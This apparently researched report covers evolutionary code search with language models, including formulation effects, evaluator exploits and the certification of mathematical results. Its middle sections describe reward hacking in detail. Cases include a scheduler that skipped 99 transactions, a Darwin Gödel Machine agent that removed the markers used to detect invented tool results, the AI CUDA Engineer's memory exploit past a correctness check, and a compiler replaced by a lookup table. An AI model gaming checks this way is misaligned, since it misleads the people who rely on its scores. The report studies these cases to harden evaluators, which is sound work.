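The largest improvement in Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical experiments came from changing the question. The uncertainty inequality concerns an even function *f* and its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a combination of waves. Let *A*(*f*) be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. If neither function is positive at zero, the product of *A*(*f*) and the same distance for the transform can't be smaller than some constant *C*. The product for any suitable function is therefore an upper bound on *C*.

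Mathematicians had searched among functions of the form

*f*(*x*) = (α₀*H*₀ + α₁*H*₄ + α₂*H*₈ + α₃*H*₁₂) e^(−π*x*²),

where the *H*s are standard polynomials evaluated at √(2π)*x*. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is just *A*(*f*)². A search only has to choose the coefficients α.

The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, and so did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had within the old one.

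The earlier tie at 0.3521 is therefore weak evidence about which search is better, because four terms probably left almost no room for improvement. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the functions in Erdős's problem to ten steps, all three methods also tied, at 0.3824, which is worse than the 0.381 or so they had reached without the limit. The records for the second autocorrelation inequality also rose largely because people and programs used functions with more steps. In both cases, letting the search consider a wider range of functions could improve the result.

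### Prompts and hints

Advice in the prompt can also make one search look better than another. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing three times with its default prompt, which is full of expert advice, and all three runs found the packing that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported. With a prompt that contained little advice, one of three runs found it. With so few runs, a result at least this favourable to the expert prompt would occur by chance one time in five even if the prompts were equally good.

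The same advice made the baselines worse. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the sum of the radii fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for best-of-*N* and from 2.636 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct their own system's common mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt can therefore be unfair if people have tuned it for one of them.

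Beck and colleagues found that removing the initial advice and code from Hill Sampling didn't affect its best circle packing, but removing the starting code made its results on Erdős's problem much worse. On sums and differences of sets, the starting code seems to have been misleading. It searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are spread over a much wider range. With this code, Hill Sampling reached 1.1095 after two rounds and never improved on it. In another run, the researchers removed the code and told the model roughly how large and how spread out a good set should be. The result rose to about 1.147, or 99% of AlphaEvolve's value. They also switched to a different model and allowed programs more time, so the hint may not account for all of the improvement.

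The most striking effect of a hint was in AlphaEvolve's search for Nikodym sets, which stalled until Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible. In a plane of *q*² points with *q* = 101², the sets it found after the hint would leave out about 11 times as many points as those it had found before, ignoring constant factors. But the researchers knew this size was possible only because mathematicians had already achieved it. On an open problem, nobody can be sure that the target in a hint is achievable.

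Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction in code. It succeeded after a few hundred iterations and made slight improvements that worked for small primes. They observed that AlphaEvolve tends to keep the basic idea of the advice it receives and get as much out of it as it can.

Some developers are trying to automate this supply of ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a case in which evolution alone raised a score from 0.791 to only 0.797 in 100 iterations. Its system, DeepEvolve, first researches possible approaches and then passes a proposal to a coding agent, which writes and debugs the program. DeepEvolve clearly improved on evolution alone. Because it adds debugging as well as research, the gain can't be credited to better ideas alone, but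 the result suggests that a search can run short of ideas long before it has used its allotted compute.

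## How do programs win a score without solving the problem?

A search keeps the programs that score highest, whatever the reason, so it will build on a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator as readily as on one that solves the problem better. Researchers often call exploiting such flaws reward hacking. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, since a rewrite may skip part of the work by accident and be kept because it scores well.

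Longer searches are more likely to find flaws in the evaluator. If one rewrite in 5,000 exploits a flaw, a search that tries 100 rewrites has a 2% chance of finding an exploit, while one that tries 8,000 has an 80% chance. Real improvements also shrink as programs approach the best possible result, but that limit doesn't apply to scores gained through an exploit.

### A schedule with one transaction

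Oved and colleagues found a clear example in their 40-run comparison of EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve. One task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that lets a computer finish them quickly. Transactions that use the same data may have to wait for each other, so the order matters. The makespan is the total time the schedule takes, and the score was

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

The best program from EvoX had a makespan of 227 and scored 1,000,000/228 ≈ 4,386. The best from AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. It had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result.

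The evaluator did have a validity check, but it tested only whether the schedule was a reordering of the transactions it contained. Any list without repeats passes. In Python, the existing check and the missing one amount to:

```
len(set(schedule)) == len(schedule)   # tested: nothing appears twice
set(schedule) == set(range(100))      # never tested: nothing is missing
```

A schedule containing only transaction 57 passes the first test but fails the second. The scoring formula would give an empty schedule 1,000,000 if the evaluator accepted it.

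Each program had to schedule three such workloads, or 300 transactions in all. The table shows the best program from each method.

| Method | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 |

The flaw in OpenEvolve's program would be easier to miss, because its score was only 13% higher than EvoX's, which looks like ordinary progress. The program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. EvoX came last, although it was the only method whose best program completed all three workloads.

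Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs skipped nearly everything. A researcher who ran it once would have had a 5% chance of seeing this, and one who ran it three times about 15%. The two runs still distorted the comparison of average scores, in which AdaEvolve came first with 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX with 4,255 and OpenEvolve with 4,229. If both faulty runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below both other methods.

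The task comes from a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, whose own searches averaged at most 4,239 on it. A complete schedule can score that much, so their results may be correct despite the flaw, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

### Missing requirements and weak tests

Cheng and colleagues found similar gaps in their own evaluators. One program balanced the work of a mixture-of-experts model by giving zero weight to 97% of the model's parts, which left almost nothing to balance. They then changed the evaluator to require at least one copy of every part. Another program cut the cost of moving data between clouds by 90% because it didn't send all of the data.

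A third case involved a team of AI agents that writes software. The evaluator gave the team a higher score for making fewer mistakes, including mistakes in checking its own work. One version of the team had no checking agent, so it couldn't make any checking mistakes. That version completed 30% of the software tasks, compared with 53% for the previous version and 40% for the original.

Even when an evaluator includes every requirement, it may test one of them only approximately. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit this. Some of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but an evaluator may test it only at selected points. Suppose it tests *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function 0.01 − sin²(10π*x*) equals 0.01 at all 11 points and falls to −0.99 halfway between them. Halving the spacing between points would catch this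 function but not 0.01 − sin²(20π*x*).

AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in some experiments. A model that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100 may be good enough for occasional use. But if a search submits 5,000 bad answers, the model will accept about 50, and the search will keep them.

In another case, a program removed the evidence that its evaluator needed. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes invented tool results, such as reporting that six tests had passed when it had run none. The system's developers set up a separate search for agents that prevented this. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the markers also appeared in the model's text, the model had imitated a tool call.

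One agent got a perfect score of 2 after two modifications. It had stopped adding the markers that the evaluator used to detect invented results, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could still invent results without being caught. A search that looked only at scores would have chosen this agent over the one with the next-highest score, 1.67, which had made real progress.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

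The best-known exploit in code evolution led Sakana AI to revise published results. In February 2025 the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolutionary search with language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Sakana said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Some of the speedups Sakana AI reported for its AI CUDA Engineer were false. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter, a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels pointed out the problem. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company as saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company found other exploits too. It apologised, strengthened the evaluator and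 said it was revising the paper and its results.

The original report described its collection of kernels as "verified", but the test they had passed was faulty. The report's corresponding author, Lange, was later the lead author of the ShinkaEvolve paper.

The AI CUDA Engineer worked on problems from KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits on these tasks. In one of them, the evaluator first runs the standard code to get the right answer, which stays in the chip's memory. It then runs a new kernel that does nothing and so finishes extremely fast. If the evaluator reads the kernel's output from the same part of memory, it gets the old answer and marks the kernel correct.

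Other programs on the list write a CUDA kernel but never use it, or call an existing library instead. Their answers are correct, but the new kernel contributes nothing to them.

### How often visible gains disappear

Two studies from Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², measured how often a better score fails to carry over to more realistic tests. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao and three colleagues used 43 kernel tasks and 10 problems from past AtCoder contests. The search got feedback on how fast a kernel ran by itself, or how well a contest program did on a few cases. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and ran the contest programs on the full set of hidden cases.

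In 73.8% of the kernel tests and 46.8% of the contest tests, the visible score improved but the realistic one didn't. On the kernels, the gap grew during the search. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 58 points higher after 100 steps.

These rates also include failures that are not evaluator exploits. A kernel may run faster by itself but make no difference in a full training program, and a contest program may be tuned too closely to a few cases without any intent to cheat. The growing gap still fits the idea that a longer search finds more ways to raise the score without doing the job better.

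In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the causes by asking coding agents to build 30 large programs, such as a database or an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features.

One task was to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. An early attempt produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, an agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program, which only looked up answers in the table, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

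Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but not in combination with others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for one feature couldn't use the results of another. Stronger language models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had one. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

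### Separate checks for validity

The one-transaction schedule would have failed if the evaluator had rejected every incomplete schedule. Reducing its score of 21,277 might not have been enough, because even half of that is more than twice the score of EvoX's complete schedule. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, so that the search can reuse their good ideas. That may help during the search, but the program it returns should have to pass every validity check.

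A validity check covers only the requirements that someone thought of. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes how, in AI training, each fix tends to lead to new exploits in areas nobody was monitoring. Developers can try to find such exploits before they start a search. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes automating this work, which people have done by hand, one task at a time.

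A second evaluator can also expose an omission in the first, especially if its author works from the problem description without seeing the first one. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests did this for a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83% of the hidden tests. It mostly failed by accepting faulty programs, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite didn't test whether a compiler rejects faulty programs.

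Two evaluators can still make the same mistake if the problem description is incomplete. The second one also stops being independent if developers add its tests to the search. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents more of the harder tests, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

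Some exploits change the rules of the problem. Cheng and colleagues let a language model rewrite a whole file while searching for better ways to place AI models on chips. The model deleted the variable that set the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and carried on as if there were no limit. Allowing edits only to marked parts of the file, with the limit outside them, could have prevented this. Cheng and colleagues found exploits more common and harder to spot with whole-file rewrites, so they suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

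Developers can also run the evaluator separately from the code it tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this while training a coding model. The developers tested only the model's proposed code change, in a fresh environment, so that anything else the model had changed in its own environment couldn't affect the result. They also removed project history that might reveal the correct solution.

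These barriers wouldn't have stopped the one-transaction schedule, which just returned a short list. Hiding the evaluator wasn't enough for the Darwin Gödel Machine either. Exploits were less frequent when the code that checked for invented tool results was hidden from the agents, but the agents could still remove the code that added the markers because it was part of their own code. A safer design would have recorded real tool use outside the agents' code.

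An agent with access to its evaluator doesn't always exploit it. In the AIDE² experiment, one scoring script failed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues report that the final agent included a small repair for this. The repair was helpful, but it also protected the agent's score, so it gives little evidence of what an agent would do if damaging the evaluator raised its score more.

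### Reading the winner and questioning large gains

A person who reads the winning program, or just looks at its output, can catch exploits that no automatic check was written to detect. Anyone who saw a schedule with one transaction would know something was wrong. Cheng and colleagues say they could readily understand the programs in all their case studies; the programs averaged a few hundred lines. Larger programs are harder to understand. Srikanth and colleagues found their evolved agents difficult to interpret and couldn't tell which parts improved performance or whether some did nothing.

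Another language model can do some of the code review. The Beam developers had one inspect code that passed the tests, and gave no reward for code it identified as an exploit. But such reviewers miss many exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%.

Asking a model to review its own search works even less reliably. In the study of kernels and contest problems, the researchers tried this after each improvement in the visible score. The share of tests with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels and rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the contest problems. They also tried reviews at random steps. On the kernels, a 15% chance of a review at each step seemed to help, while 10% and 20% didn't, so some of the apparent benefit may have been luck.

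A very large gain is a good reason to look for a fault. A simple calculation can sometimes show that a result is impossible. If a kernel has to read one gigabyte from memory and the chip can read at most 2,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel can't finish in less than half a millisecond. Any faster time means the kernel skipped some work or the clock was wrong.

Where no such limit is known, a large gain may be real. The proof that lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4 was a far bigger advance than any in decades, and it was correct. Discarding every surprising result would discard discoveries too, so it is sensible to withhold the claim until someone can explain the gain. But this check helps only with exploits that look surprising. It would have caught AdaEvolve's score of 21,277, but probably not OpenEvolve's 4,973, which only a count of the transactions could have exposed.

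## How is a mathematical result certified?

A mathematical construction is easier to protect from evaluator exploits than a measured score, because people can check the final object as strictly as they like. A fast and slightly unreliable score is good enough during the search, but the published result needs a more reliable check. The table lists the main kinds of check, from weakest to strongest.

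| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point score | a quick test of every candidate | the rounding and the evaluator's code |
| Exact or interval arithmetic | no rounding errors | the evaluator's code |
| Independent checker | protection from bugs in the evaluator | that the checker tests the right conditions |
| Written proof | can cover infinitely many cases | the people who checked the argument |
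| Proof checked by Lean | a mechanical check of every step | the formal statement and Lean itself |

Some results can be certified without the strongest check. Exact arithmetic can determine whether a particular packing is valid, but a claim about every prime number needs a proof.

Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits and round the rest, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Such errors seldom matter, but cruder approximations can ruin a search. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function in the first problem they tried, and they estimated the integrals in the score numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting errors in the estimates.

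### Shrinking a packing until it is valid

Many evaluators for the 26-circle problem allow a small tolerance ε. A circle may stick out of the square by up to ε, and two circles may overlap by up to ε. If *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between two centres, the evaluator tests

- *xᵢ* ≥ *rᵢ* − ε, and the same for the other three walls;
- *dᵢⱼ* ≥ *rᵢ* + *rⱼ* − ε for every pair.

Reducing every radius by ε while keeping the centres in place turns such a packing into a valid one, as long as no radius was smaller than ε. Each circle then stays inside the walls, because *xᵢ* is at least the new radius. For each pair, the sum of the radii falls by 2ε, which more than removes an overlap of ε. The new packing therefore meets the original conditions with no tolerance, and the sum of its radii is lower by 26ε.

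With ε = 0.000001, shrinking lowers the sum by 0.000026. AlphaEvolve's packing has a reported sum of 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's has 2.63598, a difference of 0.00012. ShinkaEvolve's packing would therefore still have the larger sum after shrinking, even if its evaluator had allowed this tolerance and AlphaEvolve's had allowed none. The two records that Packomania listed in July 2026 are so close that the new packing would have to be accurate to about 0.0000002 for this argument to work.

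How much the circles must shrink depends on how the evaluator applies the tolerance. Some programs compare squared distances to avoid taking square roots. If they allow an error of ε in the squares, two circles of radius 0.1 can overlap by about 2.5ε, so each radius has to shrink by about 1.25ε. Smaller circles can overlap by more.

Sander verified his circle-packing records with a checker that shared no code with the evolved programs. It tested every condition with zero tolerance, recalculated the sum of the radii, and shrank the circles slightly to remove rounding errors. Packomania then accepted all ten records. The smallest gain was 0.125, so rounding could hardly have affected them.

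This method doesn't work for kissing numbers, because all the spheres must keep the same size. In their search for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues accepted an arrangement once the total overlap was below roughly 10⁻²⁰. They then relied on a mathematical argument to turn an approximate arrangement into an exact one.

One such argument uses points with whole-number coordinates to show that a given number of spheres can fit around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it. Each point gives the direction of one sphere from the origin, which is the center of the central sphere. The spheres don't overlap if every two directions are at least 60° apart. This is true whenever every two points are at least as far apart as any point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side between those points is then at least as long as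 the other two sides, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. A computer can check the distances without rounding because their squares are whole numbers.

### An exact bound from a step function

In the first autocorrelation inequality, each non-negative function *f* on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 gives an upper bound on the constant *C*. The bound is the largest overlap between *f* and its mirror image over all shifts *t*, divided by the square of the area under *f*. A program that tests only some values of *t* may miss the largest overlap and report a bound that is too low.

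Step functions avoid this problem. Such a function divides the interval into *n* steps of width *w* = 1/(2*n*), with heights *a*₁, …, *aₙ*. As *t* increases, the overlap between one step and the mirror image of another rises linearly from zero and then falls linearly back to zero, so its graph is a triangle. The corners of every triangle lie on grid points spaced *w* apart, starting from *t* = −1/2. The sum of the triangles is therefore straight between neighboring grid points, and its maximum occurs at one of them.

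At the *m*th grid point, the height of the curve is *w* × *Sₘ*, where *Sₘ* is the sum of all products *aᵢaⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *m* + 1. The area under *f* is *w* times the sum of the heights. The bound is therefore

*C* ≤ 2*n* × max *Sₘ* / (*a*₁ + … + *aₙ*)².

With one step of height *a*, there is only one product, and the bound is 2*a*²/*a*² = 2. With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the sums *Sₘ* are 4, 4 and 1, so the bound is 4 × 4/9 = 16/9, or about 1.778.

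If the heights are fractions, the bound is an exact fraction. This is a mild restriction, because every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. For TTT-Discover's function with 30,000 steps, an exact check takes about 900 million multiplications, which is manageable on a home computer. An upper bound also has to be rounded up. A result of 16/9 proves that *C* is at most 1.7778, but not that it is at most 1.7777.

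In one problem, AlphaEvolve exploited the way Georgiev and colleagues had estimated integrals. They write that they would use step functions of fixed width if they returned to the problem. Choosing an object that a computer can check exactly removes this kind of exploit.

### Certificates for the matrix exponent

The bounds on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, need another technique because their formula contains logarithms, which usually aren't fractions. Interval arithmetic replaces each such number with two fractions, one below it and one above it. For example, 7¹⁰ lies between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so log₂ 7 lies between 2.8 and 2.9. The computer carries both limits through the calculation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. If the upper limit of the final interval is below the claimed bound, the claim holds despite the approximations.

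Zadeh published a certificate of this kind for the bound ω < 2.37115924. The earlier formula, ω ≤ (*C* − *E*)/*M*, means that it is enough to show that

*E* + 2.37115924 × *M* − *C* > 0.

Zadeh's checker computes the left side as about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, with an interval only about 10⁻²² wide around it, so the value is certainly positive.

The search program's score could not serve as proof. The program calculated it with floating-point numbers and, for part of the work, used the average of three quantities instead of the smallest, which can make a result look better than it is. The checker uses the smallest and represents every probability as an exact fraction. It also expands the compressed description used in the search into the full construction.

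One part of the formula is the maximum of a quantity over many probability distributions, which is hard to calculate exactly. Zadeh's certificate includes extra numbers that give an upper limit on this maximum. Any positive numbers would give a valid limit, so a bad choice could weaken the bound on ω but couldn't make it false.

Anyone can run the checker offline with one command, using only Python's standard library. It doesn't use the search program's code, so a bug in that code can't affect the check. However, Zadeh produced both programs, with help from AI tools, and a misunderstanding of the formula could have affected both. The certificate also relies on a published theorem that connects the formula to ω. Zadeh describes the work as a computer-assisted proof and notes that it doesn't include a formal proof of that theorem.

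Dupont and colleagues certified their earlier bound of 2.371177 in a similar way. They rounded the solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with an upper or lower bound, whichever kept the proof valid. They were still preparing to release the code and solution when they announced the result in August 2026, so readers couldn't yet repeat the check.

Zadeh also lists a bound of 2.371169353, which a software developer released as a certificate, without a paper, one day before Zadeh's paper. Such a result is easier to verify than one described in a detailed paper whose data are unavailable.

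### A fast checker for the search, a slow one for the result

Exact checking is sometimes too slow to use during a search. In 2025, Google researchers used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. They wanted to prove a limit on how close to the best division an efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to get.

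Google Research explains that such proofs often use a gadget, a small network that translates part of a known hard problem into part of the new one. Mathematicians had already proved that any gadget with the right properties gives a limit, so AlphaEvolve only had to find a better gadget, and a computer could then check its properties. The theorem covers networks of every size, even though the computer checks only the gadget.

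AlphaEvolve's gadget has 19 points, and some of its connections carry 1,429 times as much weight as others. It lowered the limit from 0.9883 to 0.987, which means that guaranteeing 98.7% of the best possible result is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can do it unless efficient algorithms also exist for a large class of famously difficult problems.

Checking a gadget by brute force is slow because there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to assign 19 points to four groups. AlphaEvolve wrote a checker that was 10,000 times faster. It used branch and bound, a method that skips whole sets of assignments after showing that none of them can affect the result. A check that takes this program one second would take nearly three hours by brute force, which is acceptable for one gadget but too slow for thousands.

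Using an evolved checker is risky because a program can become faster by skipping cases that matter. The researchers therefore checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, which would have rejected any that the fast checker had wrongly accepted. If the fast checker had wrongly rejected a good gadget, they would have missed a discovery but not published a false theorem.

### From a pattern to a proof for every prime

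Georgiev and colleagues had two automatic ways to check the formulas that Deep Think derived for the size of AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets. First, they could compare a formula with the sets themselves. For the prime *p* = 13, the three-dimensional formula gives 697 points, and a computer can run AlphaEvolve's program to build the set and count its points. Agreement at several primes gave the researchers some confidence but couldn't rule out an error at a larger prime. Second, they could get certainty by having AlphaProof translate Deep Think's proof into Lean. This worked in three dimensions because the proof was long but fairly elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained the facts it needed.

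In four dimensions, both checks failed. Deep Think's formula gave the size only to within an unspecified constant times *p*^(3/2), so any count at a particular prime could be consistent with it. AlphaProof couldn't translate the proof either, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Automatic checking was therefore least available for the hardest mathematics, where mistakes were probably most likely.

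### Quantum programs that nobody can run yet

A formal proof can also replace an evaluator that would be impossible to run. Quantum computers could in theory simulate some molecules and materials much better than ordinary computers. But existing quantum computers are too small to run the most useful programs, and ordinary computers can test only small or restricted ones. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) therefore scored programs by what agents could prove about them.

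The researchers, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, first wrote a specification in Lean for each problem. It stated what a program must do and how to count its cost, and left blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs. Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model then filled in the blanks. Finally, a separate verifier checked each submission outside the agents' workspace. It accepted a program only if

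- the theorems and definitions matched the original specification;
- the proofs had no gaps and used only Lean's standard axioms;
- the proved cost matched the claimed cost.

These rules prevent agents from winning by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or adding a convenient axiom.

As in code evolution, every finished program in the system gets a score, and later work builds on the best programs. A shared wiki stores the lowest-cost verified program for each problem, and a new program normally has to cut the cost by at least 5% to replace it. Because the verifier has already checked these programs, a team can build on another team's work without reviewing it. The teams also discuss unproved ideas in online conferences every four hours. The researchers estimate that 39% of the cost reductions on three scientific problems came from ideas shared between teams.

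The cost in the table is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. Qubits are a quantum computer's basic units of memory, and T gates are operations that are especially resource-intensive on machines that correct their own errors.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Simulating how fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
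| Simulating a molecule's electrons and nuclei | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Finding energy levels in a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

A fifth problem was to search a list using several queries at once. When the task was to find every target in a list with more than one, the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods. The proofs cover all sufficiently long lists.

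Lean confirms the new costs but not the earlier ones, so the reductions also depend on which baselines the researchers chose. They chose with some care. For the enzyme, they included later improvements before comparing, which lowered the baseline to roughly half the best published cost.

The largest cost reduction, for arcsine, came mostly from ordinary testing rather than formal proof. Arcsine is the only one of the five problems for which an ordinary computer can quickly test useful programs. The agents used such tests to lower the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, 260 times below the baseline. They then used Lean to try operations that the tests couldn't handle, which lowered the cost by another 11%. Formal proof was essential for the other four problems, because the agents couldn't test a full-size program.

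### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. For example, if the statement about 26 circles didn't forbid overlaps, Lean would accept a proof that their radii can total 13.

In the quantum project, some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a common three-qubit operation, to report a lower count without improving the program. Their proofs were valid for the specification as written, so the researchers and teams had to correct the specification.

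A specification can also be stricter than it needs to be. For the fusion problem, a program had to be correct only for states that real electrons can be in. The laws of physics limit how many electrons can be in the same place, and the largest saving came from ignoring states that exceed this limit. The specification for the molecule required correct results even for physically impossible states, to match the earlier work, so a program couldn't save anything by ignoring them.

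People therefore still have to read the specification, although it is usually much shorter than the proof. *QEDIA* (2026) describes another Lean system for checking quantum programs, with the same division of responsibility. Lean checks the proofs, and the researchers are responsible for the specifications and for interpreting the results.

A formal proof may also differ from the accompanying written proof. OpenAI's Lean theorem on ω covers fewer kinds of program than the written proof. A Lean proof can be correct even when the written argument has a gap, if the translation filled the gap or took a different route. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about Navier–Stokes whose title warns that checking an AI's translation in Lean "does not guarantee correct natural language proofs".

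A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. The enzyme program's main saving came from mixing two ways of encoding information, an idea an earlier paper had suggested. The fusion program still needs about 106 billion T gates for each of the 500 simulations in a full calculation, while researchers expect early error-corrected quantum computers to perform about a million operations in total.

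## How can a measured gain be told from a benchmark artefact?

A forecasting program's score comes from a sample of cases, so nobody can prove that one program is better than another the way they can prove a packing valid. Even a flawless evaluator can give a misleadingly high score, because the search may have picked a lucky candidate or fitted the test cases, or the baseline may have been easy to beat.

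### The best of many noisy scores

When a search keeps the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores, that score tends to be inflated. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top score among 1,000 equally good candidates is on average 3.2 points too high. Among 100 candidates, it is on average 2.5 points too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

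Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer among 1,000 will score about 4.6 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but its score exaggerates how good it is. Halving the standard error, which takes four times as many test cases, raises the winner's real lead from 2.3 to 2.9 points and cuts the exaggeration from 2.3 to 0.7.

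A held-out test removes the bias because its errors did not affect the choice. The new score may still be a point off, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The bias returns if the team also uses the held-out cases to choose. If the team tests 20 equally good finalists on those cases and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

These figures are upper estimates for code evolution, because the candidates are often related and are scored on the same test. If the questions happen to be easy, every candidate scores too high and none gains an advantage.

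The scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues evolved for the AIME mathematics contest suggest how much noise can inflate the best score in a search. They estimate that reducing the standard deviation in accuracy to 0.5 points for a majority vote of five would take more than 60 attempts at each question. The searches made only three, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much noise, the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it is. On the next year's contest, the evolved scaffolds' accuracy fell by roughly 5 points more than that of majority voting.

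Measuring every scaffold 20 times as thoroughly would be expensive, since one ordinary evaluation typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting only the top 20%, which they estimate would cost half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly. For final results, they recommend at least ten attempts at each of the 30 questions. Repetition reduces only the noise in the model's answers, so it doesn't show how the scaffold would do on 30 different questions.

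### Luck in the search itself

A search can also find a good program by luck, and remeasuring the program will not reveal this. In the 40-run comparison by Oved and colleagues, each evaluation of a transaction scheduler used a randomly generated workload, so they tested each run's best program again. On the task of moving data between clouds, a program always gets the same score, but the ranking of the three methods still changed with the number of runs.

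Even three runs can make a result look more precise than it is. Xu and colleagues tested FlashEvolve in two separate batches on the same 40 contest problems. With 50 public cases and the same scoring, it averaged 1,664 points in one batch and 1,605 in the other. The standard deviation between runs in the second batch was only 2 points, so the method would have looked extremely stable to anyone who saw only that batch.

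A larger average gain can be less certain than a smaller one if it varies more from problem to problem. In the main comparison, FlashEvolve led AIDE by 113 points and sequential refinement by 85, but only the 85-point lead was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

It can take a lot of computing to tell a better method from a lucky one. Gupta, Lei and colleagues argue that developers often compare discovery systems using too few independent trials to tell the difference. They compared 30 versions of such systems, with matched budgets, on 12 combinations of model and problem. This took more than 3.1 million model outputs, or about 8,600 per version on each combination.

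### Using one test many times

Fresh test cases are often scarce, so developers reuse them. Suppose a search makes 50 comparisons, each between an existing agent and a new one that is no better, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. If the comparisons are independent, the search has a 92% chance of accepting at least one change that doesn't help.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method, REUSE, that limits this risk over a whole run. It gives both agents the same tasks and looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the new agent is no better, it should win each of these with a probability of at most one half. With *M* such tasks, of which the new agent wins *n*, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is at most

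*p* = [C(*M*, *n*) + C(*M*, *n* + 1) + … + C(*M*, *M*)] / 2^*M*,

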